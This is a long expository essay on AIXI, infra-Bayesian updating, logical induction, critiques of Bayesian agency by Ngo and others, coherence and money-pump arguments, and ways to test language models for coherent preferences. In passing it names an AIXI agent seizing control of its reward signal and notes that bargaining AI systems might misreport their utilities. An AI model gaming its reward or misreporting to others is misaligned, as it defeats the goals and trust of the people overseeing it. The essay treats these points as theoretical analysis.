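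An agent that judges each bet by its worst case prefers red to black, and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". No single probability distribution justifies both choices, because the first requires fewer than 30 black balls on average and the second requires more. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, one of Savage's axioms. A yellow ball wins under either bet in the second pair, so under this principle it shouldn't affect the choice. Daniel Ellsberg reported in 1961 that many people choose this way, and later experiments confirmed it. Researchers still disagree about whether people should change their choices or the axiom should be dropped.

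Worst-case planning can make an agent contradict itself. Suppose the agent plans to choose "black or yellow", but before it commits, someone draws the ball and says it isn't yellow. If the agent conditions every distribution in its set, the chance of red is between 1/3 and 1, and that of black is between 0 and 2/3. Red now has the better worst case, so the agent drops its plan.

Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this by recording what the agent would have gained if events had gone the other way. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), which applies the theory to finite problems, calls this extra number an offset. Here the offset is $60-b$, the value of the yellow balls that could have been drawn. Betting on red is worth $30+(60-b)$, which is 30 in the worst case. Betting on black is worth $b+(60-b)=60$, so the agent keeps to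 its plan.

Sets of distributions can describe part of a pattern. For the alternating sequence, one hypothesis might be that every even-numbered symbol differs from the one before it, with no claim about the odd-numbered ones. Suppose a correct guess earns a point, a wrong guess loses one, and the agent may pass. An agent that has learned this hypothesis passes on odd turns, guesses correctly on even turns, and earns 50 points in 100 turns. The two-coin Bayesian loses 50 if it passes when it considers both symbols equally likely. A person who knows the whole pattern earns 100.

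The true environment now only has to belong to some set in the hypothesis class, rather than be in the class itself. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves guarantees under this condition for repeated choices among slot machines whose payoffs the agent can describe only by such sets. In many natural cases, the total shortfall over $N$ rounds grows roughly as $\sqrt N$, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), a hypothesis may make predictions about only one recommended action in each situation.

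As *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) explains, these guarantees compare the agent with what someone who knew the right hypothesis could secure in the worst case, which is easier to match than the best hypothesis in hindsight. If the right hypothesis is vague, the agent may satisfy the guarantee and still earn very little, like the agent that passes on half its turns. Slot machines also contain no traps, so these results don't show when an agent should take an action it can't undo. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* leaves open when an algorithm with such a guarantee can run efficiently.

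Kosoy and Appel also use the worst case to handle predictors. In Newcomb's problem, their agent considers two environments, one with a full box and a prediction that it will take one box, and one with an empty box and a prediction that it will take both. Kosoy and Appel add a fictitious infinite reward for any action that contradicts the prediction, so the worst case never includes a false prediction. Taking one box is then worth a million dollars and taking both is worth a thousand, so the agent takes one. The same method makes the agent cooperate with a copy of itself if it has learned that their moves match.

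Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy introduced in 2021, also removes the boundary between agent and world. Each of its hypotheses jointly covers the state of the universe and the outputs of programs. Roughly, the universe runs a program if a different output from the program would have meant a different physical state. The agent looks for its own program among those the universe runs, instead of starting from a stream of sensor data. In this framework, the universe stops running that program if an anvil crushes the agent's chip, and a hypothesis doesn't need extra bits to single out a camera. But the theory restricts what an agent can want. Running an additional program can never count as a loss, which implies that nothing is worse than not existing. Many people would reject that as an account of their own values.

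### AIXI as a limit

AIXI's defenders reply that it was meant to describe the limit that better and better approximations approach, not an agent short of computing power. They add that real systems may cope with limited computing power in ways nobody can foresee, so it would be premature to adopt logical induction as the standard now. *Embedded Agency* agrees that a theory can be useful even if nobody can run it, but objects that AIXI does well by updating over a class that contains the truth, while an agent inside its world also has to solve problems of a different kind. The objection seems right about logical uncertainty, since that problem disappears in the limit AIXI describes.

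Defenders also say that a mixture can treat facts that are hard to compute as random. An approximation that considered only a limited number of simple environments would include one in which the digits of π come from a fair ten-sided die. It would then give each possible digit a 10% probability, as a logical inductor does, without any new theory. This works well for plain forecasting but less well for facts that depend on each other. If two long formulas produce the same digit, the die hypothesis gives a 1% chance that both produce a 7, when the right figure is 10%. The agent can learn that the formulas agree only if one of its hypotheses connects them.

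An even simpler repair for the coin example is to add the hypothesis that the symbols alternate, starting with 1. If the forecaster initially gives it a probability of one in a thousand, its probability rises to about 71% after ten symbols, because each pair of symbols multiplies its odds by about 4.8. AIXI's class already contains this hypothesis, so the example counts against a Bayesian who considers only the two coins, not against AIXI.

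No computable forecaster can include every hypothesis it might need. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave a simple argument for this in 1963. For any computable forecaster, one can write a program that runs the forecaster and outputs whichever of two symbols the forecaster gave the lower probability. The forecaster never gives the true symbol a probability above 50%. Adding this sequence to its hypotheses produces a new forecaster, which another sequence defeats in the same way. Solomonoff's predictor avoids this problem only because it is incomputable. People have the same weakness. In the 1950s David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Labs, built a machine that played matching pennies against people by looking for patterns in their choices, and it won slightly more than half of nearly 10,000 rounds.

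If an agent can't start with the right hypothesis, it may do better to keep changing than to settle on one. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, December 2025) models this situation. Its environment, like Conway's Game of Life, can run any program and applies the same local rule everywhere. The agent is a finite region of the environment, so an agent of any size has less capacity than the environment.

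They propose that such an agent should maximise what they call interactivity, which is high when the agent's future behaviour is complex but its past experience makes that behaviour easier to predict. They prove that the agent's capacity limits its interactivity, and argue that an agent that stops learning does worse than it could. In their experiments, standard deep neural networks had difficulty sustaining interactivity. Simplified networks, in which each layer only adds and scales its inputs, sustained it better and improved with size. Because interactivity directly rewards continued learning, these results don't show that an agent with an ordinary goal, such as sorting parcels, would also have to keep learning forever.

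## 2020 to 2026: whether the Bayesian framework is the wrong tool for describing agents

Logical induction and infra-Bayesianism adjust the Bayesian framework to suit agents that are smaller than their world. Some critics would rather start from a different framework. Whether AIXI's failures support these critics depends on what the Bayesian framework is for, and its defenders make three different claims about that.

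Defenders of the Bayesian framework may claim that maximising expected utility is the standard of ideal rationality, which an agent with unlimited time to think ought to meet. AIXI has unlimited time, so its failures can count against this claim, but only if conditioning or maximising causes the loss. Most of AIXI's losses have other causes. An AIXI that seizes control of its reward signal has the wrong goal, and one that a dogmatic prior stops from exploring has bad starting weights. The single-round dilemma against a copy is a better candidate for a failure of maximising. Even there, joint AIXI can cooperate while still maximising expected utility, so the case counts only against one way of calculating expected utility.

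They may instead be predicting that capable agents will come to behave like expected utility maximisers however people build them. AIXI's failures are relevant to this prediction only if they are common and damaging enough for competition or training to favour a different kind of agent.

Defenders of the Bayesian framework may instead claim only that expected utility is useful for describing agents that already exist. Economists use it to model shoppers who have never calculated an expectation. No failure of AIXI could refute this claim. A model of whether someone will insure a bicycle, for example, doesn't involve computable environments and is judged by how well it predicts decisions about insurance.

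### Ngo's lookup table

In *Against strong bayesianism* (2020), Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who later worked at OpenAI, argues against the view that the Bayesian ideal should inform how we think about less capable agents, including people and future AI systems. He does not object to Bayesian statistics.

His main example is Blockhead, an imaginary machine described by the philosopher Ned Block. Blockhead chooses its actions from a table that lists what to do after every possible sequence of inputs. Ngo supposes that the table contains the best action for every sequence that takes less than a million years to observe. For a million years Blockhead would act like an ideal superintelligence, yet studying it would teach us very little about intelligence, because it only looks things up. The table would also be absurdly big. Even if each input were a single bit, it would need about $10^{90}$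 rows for sequences of 300 inputs, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Ngo thinks a Solomonoff forecaster misleads us in the same way. It simulates every possible universe and discards those that don't fit the data. He doesn't count that as thinking, and he sees no reason to expect it to teach us about thinking, even if it gives the same answers when computation is unlimited.

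The comparison between AIXI and Blockhead is unfair in one respect. Blockhead's table lists conclusions that someone else reached, without the reasons for them, whereas AIXI's formula derives its conclusions by reasoning that one can follow. For example, it shows why an agent facing two unfamiliar levers should gamble on the first of two turns but not if it has only one turn. Ngo's complaint does hold for the question of which computations are worth doing, which limited agents face all the time. AIXI does every computation, so its formula doesn't help them choose.

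He also doubts the advice to reason more like an ideal Bayesian. In an invented dialogue, Alice takes this advice literally. She won't let the past successes of Bayesian reasoning persuade her of anything, because an ideal Bayesian has already taken account of old evidence. She proposes to spend time on hypotheses about evil demons, because an ideal Bayesian considers every hypothesis. She also sees no need to test her theories by making predictions in advance, since an ideal Bayesian gains nothing from that. Bob, a Bayesian, rejects each idea as silly for someone with limited time and human biases. He ends up recommending that she use base rates and update often, which are good habits but can be justified without AIXI.

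Economists know the general problem from the theory of the second best, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster set out in 1956. When one condition for an optimum cannot hold, satisfying the remaining conditions may make matters worse. This can happen to a reasoner like Alice, who can copy an ideal reasoner's open-mindedness but not its speed, and so would never reach a decision.

### What an ideal is good for

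A commenter on Ngo's post compared Solomonoff's forecaster to the Carnot engine, the most efficient heat engine that physics allows. An engine running between a source at 900 kelvin and surroundings at 300 kelvin can turn at most $1-300/900$, or two-thirds, of its heat into work. Knowing this limit doesn't by itself improve an engine, but an engineer can use it to work out how much room for improvement is left and to see that a hotter source would raise the limit.

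The analogy is slightly too favorable to AIXI, because Carnot's limit can be calculated for a given engine and AIXI's expected reward can't be calculated at all. Solomonoff's error bound is more like Carnot's limit, but it contains the length of the shortest program for the world, which no general method can find.

Another commenter described a large company's spelling and grammar checker that multiplied a prior by a measure of the evidence. Years of changes had scattered the formula over many files, and nobody there remembered that the program worked this way. After reconstructing the formula, the commenter noticed that its two exponents differed for no good reason. Engineers had fitted them to data, but part of the test set had leaked into the training set, so the fit only seemed to help. Fixing the evaluation and making the exponents equal improved the program. This is one person's recollection,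 and the final exponents still weren't 1, the value in Bayes' rule, but knowing the ideal form did expose a mistake. By contrast, a commenter who had worked for ten years as a data journalist reported that people in that trade very rarely found explicit Bayesian calculation useful.

A researcher who studies conflict between AI systems defended a more modest use of the framework, treating the Bayesian agent as a fiction useful for finding weaknesses that many limited agents share. Ngo answered that one might as well study infinitely large animals to learn what animals of limited size have in common. The idealization has been more useful here than that comparison suggests, because the calculation for an agent that stands at a locked door and never tests its fears also explains why volunteers kept pressing a button to prevent shocks that had already stopped.

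The same researcher hoped that AI systems with explicit probabilities and utilities could bargain instead of fighting. For example, if two systems disagreed about a plan, each could state the utility it assigns to every outcome.

| Outcome | Worth to X | Worth to Y | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's plan | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Y's plan | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Compromise | 8 | 8 | 64 |
| Fight | 0 | 0 | 0 |

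In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the outcome that gives the highest product of the two sides' gains over having no agreement. Here that outcome is the compromise. It would also help if the systems stated their probabilities. If each gives itself a 90% chance of winning a fight, the two figures add up to 180%, and both can see that at least one of them is too confident.

Ngo replied that nobody has good reason to think explicit utility functions are feasible in practical AI systems, and that he would discourage people from spending time on them. The researcher had in mind using them only on limited occasions, such as in a negotiation, and this seems less far-fetched. The systems would still need some reason to report their numbers honestly.

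### Degrees of truth

Ngo (2024), in *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, questions the Bayesian ideal's basic concepts rather than its remoteness. He divides Bayesianism into five parts: ideal reasoners use statements that are true or false, give each a probability, treat that probability as a subjective degree of belief, obey the laws of probability at every moment, and update by Bayes' rule. Ngo rejects the idea that statements are simply true or false, whereas logical induction drops the requirement to obey the laws of probability at every moment, and radical probabilism drops the requirement to update by Bayes' rule.

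Ngo wants to judge whole models instead of separate statements, because much of what people say is true only roughly or in some senses. A shop "500 metres away" is probably not exactly that far. There is water in a refrigerator that holds only an aubergine, but not in the sense that a thirsty person means. "The Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, yet it implies that every point on the surface is equally far from the centre, which would mean there are no mountains. Within the spherical model, this claim about distances is exactly true. The model as a whole is closer to the truth than a flat Earth, and it is useful for astronomy but not for choosing a place to ski.

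Ngo thinks the limits of Bayesianism matter most in science. Bayesians measure evidence in bits, each of which halves the remaining possibilities. If every doctorate in fundamental physics had contributed one usable bit towards uniting quantum theory with gravity, physicists would have finished long ago, since 1,000 bits are enough to pick out one theory among $10^{301}$. They haven't, because the hard part is constructing a theory worth testing, and Bayes' rule gives almost no help with that. Ngo regards Bayesianism as a special case that applies once somebody has written down all the relevant hypotheses and exactly one of them is completely true.

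John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, agreed with the emphasis on models but thought degrees of truth were a step in the wrong direction. The error in "500 metres" is measured in metres, and converting it to a degree of truth loses information. A Bayesian can describe the distance with a bell curve centred on 500 metres with a standard deviation of 50. The chance of exactly 500 is then zero, and the chance of a distance between 450 and 550 is about 68%. A Bayesian can also assign probabilities to what a speaker means by "water". Abram Demski, who had argued for radical probabilism, took Ngo's side and defended degrees of truth as an imperfect improvement.

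Wentworth's reply deals with the shop and aubergine examples but not the physicists example, because it assumes a model that already contains the right unknowns. He grants that Bayesianism itself offers little help with building such a model. But degrees of truth don't help the physicists either, and Ngo concedes in *Why I'm not a Bayesian* that nobody can yet define them, even in principle. According to a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur, Ngo tries in a later post to build a formal alternative on logical induction.

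AIXI avoids this difficulty by starting with every computable hypothesis, so it never has to invent one. The objection therefore counts against using AIXI to explain how a scientist, or a machine doing science, comes up with new hypotheses, but not against AIXI as an ideal.

### Agents made of smaller agents

Ngo proposes an alternative he calls coalitional agency. Cole Wyeth heard him present it at a conference at Carnegie Mellon University and replied in writing. As Wyeth understood him, Ngo held that agents are made up of cooperating subagents, that they need this structure to handle domains where they must form new concepts, and that AIXI is therefore irrelevant to understanding agency.

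Wyeth pointed out that if every agent consists of agents, the division never ends. He also gave counterexamples. A simple chess engine searches ahead and scores positions by a fixed rule, without any subagents. The approximation of AIXI that taught itself several games keeps its beliefs separate from its reward. Even coalitions found in nature tend to behave like single agents. The Portuguese man o' war is a colony of small organisms that specialize in floating, stinging or digesting, but people easily mistake it for one jellyfish.

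Ngo answered that the division stops at subagents with very narrow jobs. A subagent that picks up a cup might get a utility of 1 for succeeding within the next second, 0 for failing and -10 for knocking the cup over. He doesn't mind calling that a utility maximiser. Above this level, he thinks an agent needs parts that don't share concepts. One part may devise a clever plan that a second part can't criticise in the plan's own terms, even though the second part's rules of thumb predict that the plan will fail. Merging the two parts would lose something that one of them had noticed.

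They also disagreed about whether coalitions last. Wyeth took Nash bargaining as a possible model, and it does behave differently from a single maximiser. If X and Y in the table above couldn't compromise, tossing a coin between their plans would be worth 5.5 to each on average, a product of 30.25, and the coalition would prefer the toss to either plan for certain. An expected utility maximiser never prefers a coin toss to both of its outcomes, because it values the toss at their average. Wyeth suspected that subagents would eventually pick a leader at random, and that the whole agent would then maximise the leader's utility. Ngo objected that this wastes a great deal. In the table it does, since a random leader is worth 5.5 on average to each system and the compromise is worth 8.

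Ngo and Wyeth disagreed less about AIXI than it first appeared. Ngo said that coalitional agents and AIXI-like agents become the same in the limit. He expects AIXI to matter once agents can plan in the real world as precisely as Stockfish plans in chess, a level he places well beyond superintelligence. Wyeth asked whether coalitions were then just a way to approximate an agent with beliefs and goals. Ngo said no, because nobody yet knows what it means for an agent that still has to learn new concepts to approximate such an agent.

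Wyeth, AIXI's most active defender in these disputes, later made a considerable concession to its critics. He wrote that he was increasingly convinced that Bayesianism is an incomplete theory of intelligence and may not be the best foundation for research on agents. His concession rests more on the problem of missing hypotheses than on any single game that AIXI loses. He had come to doubt that the hypothesis class of an agent living inside its environment ever contains the true environment. He now saw Bayesian learning as one good method among several for combining expert advice. He still endorses it where someone can write down a reasonable class that contains the truth, and he remained unconvinced by coalitions.

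### Money pumps

Capable agents might be forced towards maximising expected utility, whatever the merits of that ideal. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2007 that an agent which doesn't maximise expected utility can be exploited, and Yudkowsky developed the idea. Advanced AI systems would presumably not let others exploit them, so they would end up behaving as maximisers. People call this a coherence argument.

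The standard illustration is a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot, and will pay a penny to swap what it has for something it prefers. If it starts with an apple, it will pay to swap it for a banana, then a carrot, and then the original apple. It loses three pennies each round, so after 100 rounds it has lost three dollars.

The argument connects money pumps to expected utility through a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. By this theorem, an agent's choices between gambles maximise the expected value of some utility function exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms. If violating any axiom exposed the agent to a money pump, an agent immune to money pumps would maximise expected utility. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines how far this argument works, drawing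 on a book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson.

| Axiom | What it requires | Pump against breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent prefers one of any two options or is exactly indifferent | Yes, but disputed |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Yes |
| Independence | Preferring A to B means preferring a chance of A to the same chance of B, other things equal | Yes |
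| Continuity | If A beats B and B beats C, some gambles on A and C beat B and others lose to it | None known |

Someone who violates the continuity axiom may pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of disaster, and just as much to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk. This looks odd, but it doesn't guarantee a loss. Bales adds that a machine built to reduce suffering might behave this way if it gave infinite weight to the worst outcomes, and that it isn't clear anyone could exploit it.

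### Thornley's objection

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that the theorems people cite for the coherence argument don't say what the argument needs. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem links axioms to utility functions and doesn't mention exploitation. Neither does Savage's. Dutch book arguments do, but they restrict an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. Another result, the complete class theorem, concludes that an agent which avoids dominated policies maximises expected utility, but it assumes from the outset that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. (A policy is dominated if another does at least as well in every case and better in some.)

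The weak point is completeness, the assumption that an agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. Someone might be unable to rank a Fabergé egg against a lost wedding album. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If it doesn't, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and no utility function can represent their preferences.

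A trader might try to exploit the gap like this:

1. The agent has the egg and $100. The trader offers the album for both, and the agent accepts, since it prefers neither.
2. The trader offers the egg alone for the album, and the agent accepts again for the same reason.
3. The agent has the egg it started with and has lost $100.

Thornley's answer is a policy of never taking an option worse than one already turned down. An agent that has given up the egg with $100 refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. The policy never requires the agent to act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can work out what it would do later.

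Yudkowsky objected that an agent with no preference between two goods won't mind swapping them in whichever direction completes the money pump. He also asked for an example of something such an agent would actually do, and compared the agent to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it wants nothing. Thornley replied that a rock counts as indifferent between everything, so its preferences are complete, while his agent can be as powerful as one likes. Thornley is right that having no preference doesn't oblige an agent to accept every swap. But he admitted that he didn't know how to make his example concrete enough to satisfy Yudkowsky, and without a concrete example it is hard to judge how much such agents would differ from maximisers in practice.

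Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, accepted most of Thornley's facts but disputed their importance. He argued that informal statements of theorems always leave out some assumptions, and he had pointed out years earlier that no coherence argument shows that an agent must have preferences at all. Thornley agreed that an agent can be represented as a maximiser if it has complete, transitive preferences and avoids dominated strategies.

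Wentworth had suggested that an agent with gaps should trade only for something it strictly prefers. Thornley notes that this policy can also make the agent miss gains. If it is offered the album for its egg, and then the egg plus $100 for the album, it turns down the first trade and never gets the $100. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, two speakers argue over whether this matters. One thinks competition explains why outsiders can't drain resources from successful systems, but sees no equally strong pressure on those systems to do more than avoid such losses. The other expects very capable AI systems not to pass up free valuables. That expectation is reasonable when the valuables are common, but it rests on a guess about which opportunities will arise rather than a theorem.

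### Whether AI would avoid exploitation

Even if there were money pumps for all four axioms, AI systems wouldn't necessarily be immune to them. Bales observes that company boards face fierce competition and still decide by majority vote. Two of three directors may prefer plan X to Y, two may prefer Y to Z, and two may prefer Z to X, even though each director's preferences are consistent. A supplier could in principle money-pump such a board, but boards keep voting, so presumably the danger is small or the benefits of voting outweigh it.

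Bales expects something similar for AI. A money pump harms an agent only if somebody knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and controls the goods in question. Such a person could usually cheat the agent more simply, for instance by lying to it, which the axioms don't prevent. Developers could also put the effort needed to make a system immune to pumps into teaching it about finance or fraud instead, and satisfying the axioms across every fine-grained situation takes more computation than any machine has. Bales concludes that competition and training will probably bring AI systems closer to maximizing expected utility, especially in situations they meet often, but won't make them do so fully.

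He then argues that we would learn nothing if they did get there. The agent that paid three pennies to get its apple back might have wanted a banana at noon, a carrot at one and an apple at two. AI Impacts makes the same point about a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then to fly home. The traveller hasn't been money-pumped if they wanted a few days in Paris. If utilities can depend on the whole history, every possible behaviour maximises some utility function.

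The claim is informative only when something else limits what the agent might want, as AIXI's definition does. For a future AI system, limiting this would require evidence from how people train it, or an argument that simple goals are more likely. Bales suspects that such knowledge might be more useful than the formula, and recommends using several models side by side, including game theory and looser ideas of what it means to pursue a goal.

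This weakens the prediction that capable agents will converge on maximising expected utility, but it gives little support to AIXI's critics. Bales's reasons concern the computing resources that maximising expected utility requires, and none involves a case where it goes wrong for an agent that, like AIXI, has unlimited computation.

### AIXI as a reference point for superintelligence

Bales and Wyeth co-wrote a 2026 Google DeepMind report with Hutter, Legg, Orseau and others. In it, Genewein and colleagues imagine a single scale of machine intelligence, based on the Legg-Hutter measure, with AIXI as the upper bound. They place artificial general intelligence at about the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence would have to beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and do so in perhaps a tenth of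 the time.

They use the measure informally, because nobody can compute it, to support the idea that intelligence comes in degrees and that nothing obvious stops it at the human level. They also warn against comparing an untrained AIXI with a trained language model. AIXI is a learning algorithm, so the fair comparison is with a language model's architecture and training method together. A comparison with a trained model is fair only if AIXI is first given the same training data. A specialised system may still do better on a narrow set of tests, but AIXI must eventually outperform it as the tests become more varied.

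Genewein and colleagues also see a looser link to current practice. Training a large model to predict text amounts to compressing the text, which can be seen as a limited approximation of Solomonoff's forecaster. Following AIXI's design would mean adding explicit planning to the model, which developers do when they build agents around language models. They call these arguments incomplete and admit that such theory hasn't been the main driver of modern AI. They think engineers may build a superintelligence before anyone has unified the theory.

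Only the claim about ideal rationality is involved here, and Ngo could accept much of it, since he agrees that AIXI-like agents lie at the far end of the scale. Leike and Hutter's work on bad priors is a bigger problem for the scale, because AIXI is guaranteed to rank highest only if the scale and the agent use the same universal Turing machine.

### How to test a language model

An experimenter could directly test how well the framework describes language models by having one choose between pairs of outcomes from a long list and counting how often three outcomes form a cycle, as the apple, banana and carrot do. A model with strict, transitive preferences would produce no cycles. A model that chose at random would produce cycles in about a quarter of the groups of three, because two of the eight possible patterns of choice among three options are circular.

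Finding no cycles in the model's preferences wouldn't prove that a utility function fits them. If the model has to pick one of two outcomes, its choice doesn't show whether it is indifferent between them or has a preferential gap. To distinguish the two, the experimenter would have to add a small bonus to one outcome and see whether the choice changes. Stated preferences may also depend on wording, so it would help to ask each question in several ways.

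Bets can test whether a model's probabilities are consistent. If a model gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election, someone who trusts the model should be willing to pay 60 cents for a bet on each party that returns a dollar if that party wins. The two bets cost $1.20 and return at most a dollar, because only one party can win, so the bettor loses at least 20 cents.

Testing how a model learns takes several rounds. Suppose a model recommends one of three flights to a user whose tastes it doesn't know, and after each of five rounds it learns which flight the user wanted. A Bayesian would use every round to revise its estimate of the user's tastes. A model that used only the first round might still answer each question coherently, so the Bayesian framework could describe its individual choices well even though it describes its learning badly.

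Any result might hold only until the model's next round of training. Reinforcement learning on twin dilemmas changed which decision theory Kimi K2.6 endorsed, and other training could make a model more or less coherent.
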